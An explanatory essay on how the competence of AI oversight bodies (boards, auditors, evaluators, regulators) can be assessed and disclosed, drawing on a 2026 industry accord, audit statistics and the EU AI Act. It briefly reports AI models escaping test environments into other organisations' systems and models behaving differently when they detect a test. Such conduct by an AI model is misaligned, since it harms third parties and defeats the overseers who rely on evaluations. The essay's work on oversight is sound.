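# How the competence of AI oversight bodies is assessed and disclosed

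## Who oversees AI systems, and what competence means

AI oversight means checking how an organisation builds or uses artificial intelligence. The checking is meant to be done by people who neither build nor run the systems, and an oversight body is a group formally assigned to do it. Some oversight bodies watch frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that train the most capable general-purpose models. Many more watch organisations that only use AI, such as a bank that scores loan applications with a model somebody else built, or a hospital that sorts scans with one. The two settings require quite different knowledge, but the bodies in both fall into the same four kinds.

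### The four kinds of oversight body

A board of directors heads a company and is accountable for all of it. Larger boards delegate parts of their work to committees of a few directors, such as a safety or risk committee.

Internal audit is a unit inside an organisation that checks whether controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. A control is any measure meant to prevent or catch a problem, such as a test before release or a rule that two people must approve a change.

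An outside assessor is an auditor or model evaluator from another organisation who checks a company's AI systems or controls. Auditors typically check whether the company's controls exist and work as described, while model evaluators test the model itself, for instance by trying to get it to help with a cyberattack.

A regulator is a public authority that holds companies to the law.

| Body | What it decides | Whom it reports to | Who appoints it |
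|---|---|---|---|
| Board or its committee | Whether management is handling risk acceptably, and who runs the company | Shareholders; a committee reports to the full board | Shareholders usually elect directors; the board picks the committee |
| Internal audit | What to examine, and whether the controls work | The board or its audit committee | The board, or management with the board's approval |
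| Outside assessor | Whether a system or control meets agreed criteria | The client, and sometimes the public | Usually the company under assessment |
| Regulator | Whether a company has broken the rules, and what follows | The legislature, with courts able to review its decisions | The government, under a statute |

These are the usual arrangements, and they vary by country and company. As the last column shows, the company or its owners choose every body except the regulator. This is not improper in itself, since companies also choose the accountants who audit their books, but it makes reporting lines very important. Governance Authority's *Internal Audit Independence*, an entry in a trade glossary, describes independence as a matter of structure, with internal auditors reporting to the audit committee or the board so that managers have less influence over them. The same entry describes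 objectivity as the individual auditor's unbiased mindset. An external auditor has to be independent of the company as a whole.

An auditor can be independent and objective, with no conflicts of interest, and still not understand the system they are auditing, for example because they know nothing about neural networks.

### Competence, capability and performance

Competence is the knowledge and skill to do a stated oversight task, shown by evidence. The definition refers to a stated task because nobody is competent at AI oversight in general. Someone who can judge whether a hiring model treats women fairly may have no idea whether a frontier model could help a chemist make a nerve agent. The definition requires evidence because a job title or reputation alone does not show competence.

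A competent body also needs capability, which means the staff, money, tools, access to information and legal or formal authority to act. AI researchers use the same word for what a model can do, but here it means the overseers' capability unless the text refers to a model's. Performance is what the body found, missed and decided, and what changes it brought about.

Suppose a developer's board sets up a safety committee of a machine-learning professor, a former head of security at a bank and an engineer who used to investigate air crashes. They know what to ask, but they meet for only two hours a quarter, have no staff, see only the slides that management prepares, and cannot delay a release. In two years they raise no problems and change no decisions. The committee has competence but almost no capability or performance. Better-qualified members would not help. An outsider who saw only the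 members' biographies would probably still rate the committee highly.

Transparency means that others can see the evidence about an overseer's competence, capability and performance. Accountability means that someone can demand an explanation and impose a consequence. Either can exist without the other. A company that publishes a damning audit report and changes nothing is transparent, but it is unaccountable if nobody can penalise it. A head of internal audit whom the board questions in private and can dismiss is accountable, even though the public sees none of this.

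### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, includes roles for boards, internal checkers and outside assessors. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI of any kind. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

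Sundar Pichai signed the text for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which is better known for selling the chips other companies use to train their models. The text is one page long, with a second page for signatures. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called it "deliberately light-touch". That summer, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

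The companies committed themselves to four layers of controls and auditing, which Mascellino and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describe in much the same way:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking into systems.
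2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that somebody fixes the problems they turn up.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

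The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and left open the possibility that laws or regulations would one day take over the same measures.

This list of who should be checking is quite complete, but it covers much less of what the checkers should know. Mascellino and Open Magazine both go through the layers one at a time, and neither mentions any qualification for the internal team or the directors, or any rule on who may act as the external auditor. They write that the controls should be "robust", the internal team "empowered", and the auditor and board committee "independent". "Empowered" describes capability and "independent" describes freedom from influence, but no adjective in either account concerns knowledge or skill. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raised the matter by asking who audits the AI auditors, though she has a commercial interest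 in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI assessments.

Reporting has a similar gap, because in both accounts the reports go no further than the board committee. A company's directors can use them to hold its managers to account, but outsiders get no evidence unless the company chooses to publish some.

### How the layers relate to the "three lines"

Risk managers will recognise most of this from the three lines model, which banks and other large firms have long used to divide up the checking of risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, called it the "three lines of defence" until 2020. The first line is the managers and staff who run the business and own its risks. The second line is specialists, such as compliance officers and risk managers, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line but still answer to management. The third line is internal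 audit, which answers to the board, and the board sits above all three lines. Governance Authority's *Internal Control* briefly describes the same division, with the board overseeing, management designing and running the controls, and internal audit evaluating them.

The Accord's internal controls are mostly first-line work, with some second-line monitoring. Its board committee corresponds to the board, which sits above the lines. The external auditor is outside the lines, so the Accord's third layer is not the same as the third line. The internal checking team belongs to the second line if it answers to the managers whose controls it checks, and is internal audit if it answers to the board. Mascellino mentions reports from "internal auditors" to the board committee, which suggests internal audit. But a team can send reports to a board and still depend on a manager for its budget and promotions,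 and the Accord's published summaries leave open whether this team does. The obvious course for a company that wants to comply cheaply would be to rename part of an existing safety team.

### The dispute over self-policing

The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The administration sees this as a strength. Trump argued partly that outsiders would struggle to oversee the models, telling reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. He also said that the companies were already policing themselves and understood that they had to, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump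 expects the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA to catch anyone who misuses a model. The vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force, which had set out principles for AI and possible legislation. Detailed technical rules written into a statute could become outdated in the same way.

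Trump's point about complexity also has some merit. The company that trained a frontier model holds much of the knowledge about how it behaves, and a badly prepared inspector could waste everyone's time or, worse, declare a dangerous system safe. But it is an odd argument to make for this document, under which an external auditor goes into the company to do just what Trump calls very hard. If few outsiders can do the work, it matters a great deal whether the auditor a company hires is one of them. The appeal to law enforcement is weaker, because prosecutors mostly act after the harm and need a law that somebody has broken.

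On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball, the report drew on company emails, and the warnings came before the breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This is one newspaper's account of one company, but if it is right, people at OpenAI understood the danger and could not get anyone to act on it, which is competence without capability. A defender of the Accord could reply that an empowered checking team and a board committee exist to prevent this, but that depends on the committee's members recognising a serious warning when one reaches them.

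Those present disagreed about how much they had settled. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called the Accord a start.

Critics wanted consequences that do not depend on the companies' goodwill. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, argued for legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions. In the terms used here, Pascal was asking for accountability to someone outside the company. Some outside accountability already exists without the Accord. Duball mentions a class action in a California court that accuses OpenAI of breaking a computer-fraud law in the Hugging Face incident. A court can demand an explanation and award damages, but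 only for harm that has already happened, and usually years later. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted the pact with the European Union's approach, in which a public regulator has legal powers over the same developers.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, raised the objection most directly relevant to competence. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) argued that the Accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could narrow the scope by asking its external evaluator to test for help with chemical weapons but not with hacking, or limit the scale by counting a week of testing as an assessment when the evaluator thinks the job needs three months. Either way, it would still have an independent evaluator and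 a report for the board committee.

Competence is always judged against a stated task, so whoever states the task also decides how much the overseers need to know. A company that sets its evaluator an easy task can then truthfully say that the evaluator was competent to do it.

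## Why overseers' competence should be disclosed

The six companies that signed the Accord have since agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that each will form an internal team to monitor safety and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by the end of January 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Some of the companies will probably announce eventually that an independent auditor has examined their controls and found them sound. How far people can rely on that announcement depends on how good the auditor is at finding faults.

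### Why outsiders rely on the verdict

Most people affected by an AI system cannot check it themselves. A hospital that buys a model to sort scans usually cannot see how the developer trained it. Someone who worries that a frontier model could help make a pathogen could not safely test this, even with full access to the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more about AI systems would help only up to a point. Companies have good reasons to keep many safety details confidential, and interpreting those details often takes an expert. It therefore proposes that auditors see the confidential material and publish conclusions outsiders can rely on, as financial auditors do. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in the proposal, but it is hard to see how else the public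 could learn much about a system whose details must stay secret.

An outsider who relies on an audit has to trust the auditor instead of the company. This is an improvement because information about an auditor is much safer to publish than information about a model, and because people can test an auditor without being able to do the auditor's job. They only have to plant a known fault and check whether the auditor finds it.

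At present, outsiders often lack much more basic information than how competent an overseer is. In January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, some companies did not disclose who their evaluators were, and Google DeepMind frequently mentioned outside assessments without naming the assessors. Companies disclose even less about internal audits. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that the results of these audits rarely reach anyone outside the company, which is partly why outsiders do not see them as credible or independent.

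### What a clean report is worth

A reader who sees only a clean report cannot tell whether nothing was wrong or the reviewer missed a problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, which in psychology means picking out a real signal among distractions. Overseers search for cues that something is wrong, and they can miss those cues if they are poorly trained or their attention lapses.

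A simple example shows how much an overseer's competence matters. An overseer's detection rate is the share of real or planted problems it finds. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 controls of a certain kind are defective, and that reviewers never raise false alarms.

- A reviewer with a 90% detection rate finds 180 of the defects and misses 20. The 20 get clean reports, and so do the 800 sound controls. The chance that a control with a clean report is defective is therefore 20 ÷ 820, or 2.4%.
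- A reviewer with a 30% detection rate finds 60 of the defects and misses 140. Now 940 controls get clean reports, and the chance that one of them is defective is 140 ÷ 940, or 14.9%.

Before any review, the chance that the safeguard did not work was 20%. A clean report from the stronger reviewer lowers that chance to 2.4%, while a clean report from the weaker reviewer lowers it only to 14.9%, although the two reports may be worded identically. A bank might reasonably accept a 2.4% risk and refuse a 14.9% risk.

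The general formula is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. If *p* is the share of controls that are defective and *d* is the detection rate, then:

chance of a defect after a clean report = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

| Detection rate | Chance of a defect after a clean report, if 20% of controls are defective | The same, if 50% are defective |
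|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| 60% | 9.1% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

The right-hand column perhaps better represents new kinds of control. In that column, the gap between a strong reviewer and a weak one is 32 percentage points.

Suppose a reader knows that half of all reviewers are strong and half are weak, but doesn't know which kind wrote the report. In the 20% case, the two kinds together miss 160 defects and issue 1,760 clean reports, so the reader should put the chance of a defect after a clean report at 9.1%. That estimate is too high if the reviewer was strong and too low if the reviewer was weak. The reader's uncertainty also gives companies a bad incentive. Weak reviewers issue more clean reports, and readers value each one just as highly, so a company that mainly wants a clean report has reason to hire a weak reviewer.

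Real reviewers do raise false alarms. If both reviewers also wrongly flag 10% of the sound controls, the figures for clean reports hardly change (2.7% and 16.3%), but only about 69% of the strong reviewer's alarms and 43% of the weak one's are real. A reader therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate as well as the detection rate. Either rate can differ a lot between kinds of fault, since someone who finds nearly every security hole may be very poor at spotting unfair treatment of job applicants.

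### When the company chooses and pays the overseer

Now suppose the reviewer with the 90% detection rate leaves half of their findings out of their reports. Of the 200 defects, 90 are reported and the other 110 get clean reports. The chance of a defect after a clean report is then 110 ÷ 910, or 12.1%, which is nearly as bad as with the weak reviewer who reports everything they find.

Overseers often have reasons not to disclose everything. The companies under the Accord hire their own auditors, and Desai pointed out that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. Model evaluators need the developer's permission to test its next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this may put them under implicit pressure to soften their conclusions, even where their fee does not depend on the result. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen,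 which had skilled accountants but earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from advising it, before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

The best evidence on this comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year field experiment there. The sample was 473 plants in two cities, according to 3ie, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation. For 233 of them, the researchers changed the rules:

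- Auditors went to plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements, again at random, to check the auditors' reports.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old rules, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new rules, they reported more truthfully and falsely reported far fewer plants as compliant. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

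This is strong evidence that pay and selection can corrupt an audit, and that checking the auditors is worthwhile. It is weaker evidence for disclosure, because the changes did not include publishing the auditors' records. The changes were made together, so nobody can say how much the repeat measurements did on their own. Emissions are also easy to measure a second time, whereas no instrument can measure how often a language model will deceive people.

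Test scores and qualifications would not have revealed the problem with the Gujarat auditors, who seem to have known how to measure smoke. Overseers should therefore also disclose who picked them, who paid them, what other business they do with those they oversee, and whether anyone has repeated a sample of their work.

### Institutionalised distrust

In his theory of "institutionalised distrust", the legal scholar Johann Laux argued in 2023 that human oversight of AI fails when overseers lack competence or have bad incentives. He concluded that institutions should be designed on the assumption that their overseers may be unreliable, and should check them.

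The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that, paradoxically, people can trust a democratic government because it is designed as if they should not. Elections, courts and the separation of powers protect people if those in office turn out to be incompetent or corrupt.

Laux separates two degrees of oversight. A first-degree overseer can change a decision as it is made, like a doctor who rejects a model's diagnosis. A second-degree overseer reviews decisions or systems from a step away, as auditors and appeal boards do. Laux condenses twelve of Sztompka's principles into six. Four apply to both degrees, while periodical mandates and limited competence of institutions apply only to second-degree overseers.

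| Principle | What it requires | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Evidence, ideally from experiments, that the overseers can do their task | People must first agree on what a good outcome is, which is harder for fairness than for injuries |
| Periodical mandates | Rotation of auditors, so that they do not court one client for repeat work | New auditors have less experience |
| Collective decisions | Several people deciding together, to dilute any one person's bias or bad motives | Groups can polarise, or amplify their members' mistakes |
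| Limited competence of institutions | Several bodies of similar technical ability that check one another | Taking power from the ablest body is hard to justify |
| Justiciability and accountability | Rights to complain, appeal or sue, and possibly liability for negligent overseers | People need to know how the oversight failed before they can challenge it |
| Transparency | Public information on how the oversight works and how overseers perform in tests | Lay people have to be able to understand it |

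"Competence" in the fourth principle has its legal meaning, the powers that an institution holds, and has nothing to do with skill.

Together, the principles of justification and transparency suggest that somebody should test whether overseers can do the job and that the public should see the results, which is close to the argument from the clean report. Laux wanted technical standards under the European Union's AI Act to make such disclosure mandatory. The principle of accountability also depends on disclosure, because a rejected job applicant can hardly challenge a failure of oversight without knowing that it happened.

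Laux's theory mainly concerns public institutions and predates the final AI Act. Laux was more confident that the principles would improve incentives than competence, and rotation could even reduce competence. The six principles are a proposal from democratic theory, and nobody has tested them together on a real oversight body.

Disclosure also has to cover whether overseers have the power to act. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for an individual overseer to be effective: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. An overseer whose stop button does not work lacks the first, even if they meet the other three.

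Checking auditors also creates a regress, because whoever checks them needs checking too. Laux's fourth principle is a partial solution, since bodies of similar ability can check each other without a final authority above them. Publication also helps, because rival firms, academics and journalists can then look for mistakes without being officially appointed.

### Objections to disclosure

#### Credentials may reward appearance

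Once customers consider credentials, overseers have a reason to collect them whether or not they improve the overseers' work. Brundage and colleagues make a similar point about audits, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that people who must meet a target will pursue it and neglect what it was meant to measure. They add that inspectors of American financial auditors have repeatedly complained of box-ticking.

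On the earlier figures, a reader who knows nothing about the reviewer puts the chance of a defect at 9.1%. Impressive biographies might persuade the same reader that the reviewer catches 90% of defects, which would lower the estimate to 2.4%. If the reviewer actually catches only 30%, the real chance is 14.9%, and the biographies have made the reader's estimate less accurate.

Published audits can give a similar false impression. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the results of independent bias audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected the 44 reports they could find by early November 2024. They noted that even some of the auditors argue that these audits are not holistic evaluations of the tools. A job applicant who sees the words "independent audit" could easily assume that the audit evaluated the tool as a whole.

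This objection defeats the case for publishing credentials alone, but not the case for publishing evidence of overseers' performance, as long as the overseers cannot see the test in advance and readers can see what it did not cover.

#### Disclosure could show where the blind spots are

A developer that knew its auditor rarely spots faults in access logs could neglect those logs, and an attacker could exploit the same weakness. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors need to keep some of their methods private to protect future assessments. But an auditor can publish its overall detection rate, and the broad kinds of fault the rate covers, without publishing the test questions. The risk of exploitation is a reason to limit the published detail, and a regulator or accreditation body could still see the rest in confidence.

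#### Scrutiny may deter scarce experts

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. They also worry that auditors, who are far poorer than the companies they audit, may turn down the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, even though those systems most need independent review.

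Reviewers may fear legal liability, and publishing their scores could plausibly add to that fear. A specialist with a comfortable research job may not want a published score that a hostile lawyer can read out in court. If enough of the best reviewers left for this reason, more faults would go unnoticed, even though readers would know precisely how weak the remaining reviewers were, and the objection would then be strong enough to rule out disclosure.

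The effect seems more likely to run both ways. Without disclosure, a strong reviewer looks the same as a weak one and cannot charge more, so strong reviewers stand to gain from disclosure. Their remaining worries are mostly about the form it takes. Team scores expose individuals less than personal scores do, and Brundage and colleagues suggest carefully limited legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established practice.

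#### Naming staff exposes them to pressure

A company could pressure a named evaluator by hinting at a future job, and a foreign intelligence service might target anyone with access to a frontier model. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens to AI overseers, but the risk is plausible.

Naming the people who carry out an audit can make them more careful. Research on financial auditing cited by Brundage and colleagues found better results where lead auditors had to sign their findings. Outsiders can also use the names to look for conflicts of interest, such as shares in the audited company.

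A sensible compromise is to name the people who lead and answer for the work, including directors, who are generally public figures already, and to describe everyone else by skills and experience. Readers mostly need to know about collective competence, which means whether the members together have every ability the task needs. An oversight body can show this without publishing a staff list, and an accreditation body can check the individuals privately.

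#### Disclosure may change nothing

The researchers in Gujarat could change who hired the auditors and how much the auditors earned, but a member of the public who learns that an AI company's auditor misses 70% of faults cannot. Publication might even make things worse. Sterz and colleagues cite critics who fear that human oversight can serve merely to legitimise flawed systems, and publishing information about the overseers could add to that effect. Publication also costs money, and Desai concedes that assurance could become too expensive for smaller developers to take part.

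With frontier developers, someone can usually act on information about overseers' competence. A large customer can refuse to buy, an insurer can raise the premium or decline cover, and a board can replace the auditor. None of them needs a new law to do so, though a law would help with a company that ignores them all. Where nobody can act on the information, the money spent on disclosure would be better spent on the oversight itself.

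In smaller cases, such as an audit of a hospital's scan-sorting software, the auditor's detection rate should go first to the hospital's board and its regulator, who can demand a better auditor. Most patients would never read the figure, and a patient will not change hospitals because of it.

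## Setting out what the overseers must be able to do

A frontier developer filling the seats on its safety committee has to specify what members should be able to do, and "experience with AI" is too vague to help. It is safer to base the list of required abilities on the decisions the committee will have to make than on the strengths of the people available, because those people will always meet a list drawn from their own strengths.

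### From a decision to a list of abilities

For each decision, the drafter can ask four questions:

1. What is the body deciding, and what are its options?
2. What evidence will it have?
3. How could that evidence look fine when something is wrong?
4. What would a member have to know, or be able to do, to notice?

The third question is the hardest. *Keeping an Eye on AI* helps answer it by dividing monitoring into three parts, which are whether overseers have the right information, detect the cues in it, and interpret those cues correctly. If the information never reaches the overseers, they mostly need better access, which is a matter of capability, but if they have it and overlook or misread it, they lack competence.

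Take a board committee that has to decide whether a developer may release a new model after safety tests. It can approve the release, restrict it, ask for more tests or refuse. A drafter might fill in the rest like this:

| Evidence | How it can mislead | Ability needed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed at dangerous tasks | Testers gave it too few attempts or poor tools, or it behaved differently because it detected a test | Model evaluation |
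| 300 trials produced no harmful answers | The real failure rate could still be about 1% | Statistics |
| Testers could not get past the safeguards | They had a week, and criminals will have months | Security |
| The model's answers about pathogens looked harmless | The person grading them was no biologist | Biological risk |
| An outside assessor found no serious problems | The assessor tested an earlier version, or only part of the system | Assurance (knowing what an audit report does and does not cover) |
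| Managers recommend release | Their summary omits the staff who disagreed | Challenging management |

In the second row, if the model gave a harmful answer 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the tests cannot confidently rule that rate out. With a million similar requests a day, that rate would mean 10,000 harmful answers daily. A member who knows this will ask how many trials there were.

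The right-hand column is a first draft of the requirement. Each entry then needs to be worded so that somebody could test whether a person meets it. "Understands statistics" might become "can read a test report and state what failure rate the results do not rule out". Experience of running a large company may be useful on a board, but it belongs on this list only if one of the decisions depends on it.

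The method works equally well for organisations that only use AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes a system that scores recorded job interviews. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager checks individual applicants using a tool that warns of transcription errors. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of whole groups, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported problem is unfair. Each needs different training, and any one working alone could miss the problem.

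### What the EU AI Act requires

A drafter can borrow from existing fitness tests for bank directors, standards for assessors, and Article 70 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers regulators' staff. For people who oversee a particular system in use, the main legal sources are Articles 14 and 26 of the same Act. Both apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device.

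Article 14 binds the provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
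- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe stop.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The deployer may otherwise organise its resources as it likes. Authority and support are forms of capability, so the article requires capability as well as competence. It does not define "necessary", so a hospital or an employer has to work out for itself what its overseers must be able to do.

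Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The amendments did not change the wording of either article, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* and *Article 14* show.

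The amendments weakened Article 4, which covers the AI literacy of staff in general. Companies must now support the development of that literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 will still require the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the "necessary" competence, so a company should not plan their training around the weaker rule.

Article 14 also sets a precedent for requiring more than one competent person. When a system identifies people remotely, such as by matching faces in a crowd, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. But both people make the same check, while committee members usually contribute different abilities.

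These articles do not cover boards that decide on releases, or auditors. Someone drafting a requirement for either can use the articles mainly as a model, because most of the items in Article 14 are things a person can be observed doing. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying both articles, and the German standards body DIN lists a draft European standard on human oversight, titled *AI trustworthiness framework* and dated September 2026.

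### Why a list of skills is too short

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer: power, knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. They deliberately left out competence. In their view, competence makes an overseer more likely to meet the conditions, and an incompetent overseer will probably fail, but a competent one can fail too, because they may have only seconds to react or a second duty that conflicts with the first. They give the example of a personnel manager who has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only way to remedy unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

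A requirement for the release committee should therefore cover members' circumstances as well as their skills. It could bar anyone responsible for the product's launch from serving, and entitle members to see the full test results a week before they vote.

Shortly before the Act's adoption, Sterz and colleagues also criticised the list in Article 14, and the wording they criticised remains in the Act. They found the list uneven because it puts a stop button next to something as vague as understanding a system's limitations, and they wondered why it singled out automation bias among many biases. They pointed out that it mentions a system's output but never its input. This is a serious gap, since the trouble in the interview example starts with an input, the bad audio.

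Their definition covers one person at a time, but on a committee, a member who understands a danger can be outvoted by four who do not. *Keeping an Eye on AI* is more helpful here because it allows for oversight spread over several people. Its template describes each of them under four headings: abilities, authority, responsibility and intentions. "Responsibility" covers who must do what, and when they must pass a problem on. The template's developers filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. That finding is useful, but the developers tried the template only on paper and did not measure whether overseers who used it caught more faults.

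### A committee of five

Suppose somebody scores each of the release committee's five members on the six abilities. A score of 0 means no evidence of the ability, 1 means the member can follow a discussion, 2 means they can do the task unaided, and 3 means they have a long record of doing it well.

| Ability | Machine-learning professor | Former bank risk chief | Security engineer | Retired audit partner | Former software executive | Average | Members scoring 2 or 3 |
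|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Statistics | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 5 |
| Security | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Biological risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Assurance | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Challenging management | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 4 |
| **Member's average** | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | |

If the company asks for an average score of at least 1.5, the midpoint of the scale, the committee and each of its members pass, even though none of them can tell whether the model's answers about pathogens are dangerous.

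An average can also rise after a bad appointment. The company could raise the committee's average to 1.8 by replacing the professor, who has the lowest score, with a second retired auditor who scores the same as the first. The committee would then have lost the only member able to judge the model tests.

A better rule is that at least two members must score 2 or more on each critical ability. This committee fails on model evaluation and biological risk, so the company knows which expertise to recruit. It might replace the audit partner and the software executive with a biosecurity specialist (scoring 2, 2, 0, 3, 0 and 1, from the top of the table down) and a model evaluator trained in biochemistry (3, 2, 1, 2, 0 and 2). Every ability would then have at least two competent members, although the average score would fall to 1.6.

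Having two members with the same expertise is much safer than having one. If each member misses one meeting in ten, a committee with a single expert decides without that expertise 10% of the time, compared with 1% for a committee with two experts whose absences are unrelated. A lone expert can also be wrong without anyone noticing, or may have to leave the room because of a conflict of interest.

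The rule has weaknesses. Two people who trained in the same laboratory may make the same mistake. Each may also assume the other has read the report, so the committee should name one of them as the lead. Someone must decide which abilities are critical. If every ability counts as critical, the committee may grow too large to work well. If the company's managers decide, they can leave out abilities that are inconvenient for them. A reasonable test is whether missing a fault that the ability helps detect could cause severe harm that no later check would prevent.

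### Individual or collective requirements

Under a purely individual requirement, every member would need all six abilities. Hardly anyone has them all, so the company would have to leave seats empty or set the standard low enough for ordinary candidates to pass. A purely collective requirement lets three members with no understanding of AI outvote the two who understand it.

The sensible approach is to set a low minimum for each member and a high standard for the group. Each member should at least be able to follow a test report, ask what the testers left out and recognise when a question needs an expert. On the scale above, that would mean scoring 1 or more in every critical ability. The original committee would fail this requirement too.

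### Technical knowledge or willingness to challenge

Managers can usually give a confident answer to a simple question, and a director who does not know the subject cannot tell whether the answer is any good. This weakens the argument, which boards sometimes make, that directors need good judgement more than technical knowledge. The argument still has some merit, since a shrewd outsider can expose a weak case by asking simple questions.

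The reverse problem, where the committee has both technical ability and willingness to challenge management but never in the same person, is easier to overlook. In the table, the professor is the only member who could spot a flawed model test, but is also the least likely to press the point with the chief executive. A drafter can address this by requiring that, for each critical technical ability, at least one qualified member also scores 2 or more on challenging management. The model evaluator in the revised committee meets that condition for both model evaluation and biological risk.

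### Members' own knowledge or hired advisers

A company might object that it does not need a biologist on the board because it can hire one for an afternoon. For narrow questions that come up once a year, hiring an adviser is plainly cheaper, and the adviser may well know more than any director would.

Advisers have limits, though. They answer the questions they are asked, so someone on the committee has to know to ask about pathogens. They have no vote, and they may not be in the room when managers explain the problem away. If management picks and pays them, they have the same reason to be agreeable as any other assessor the company pays.

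For critical abilities, advisers should supplement the members' knowledge but not count towards the two. Where suitable people are too scarce, an adviser could fill the gap for a limited time, provided that the committee chooses the adviser and the adviser sees the same papers as the members and attends the whole discussion. The company should still report the gap.

### Setting a review date

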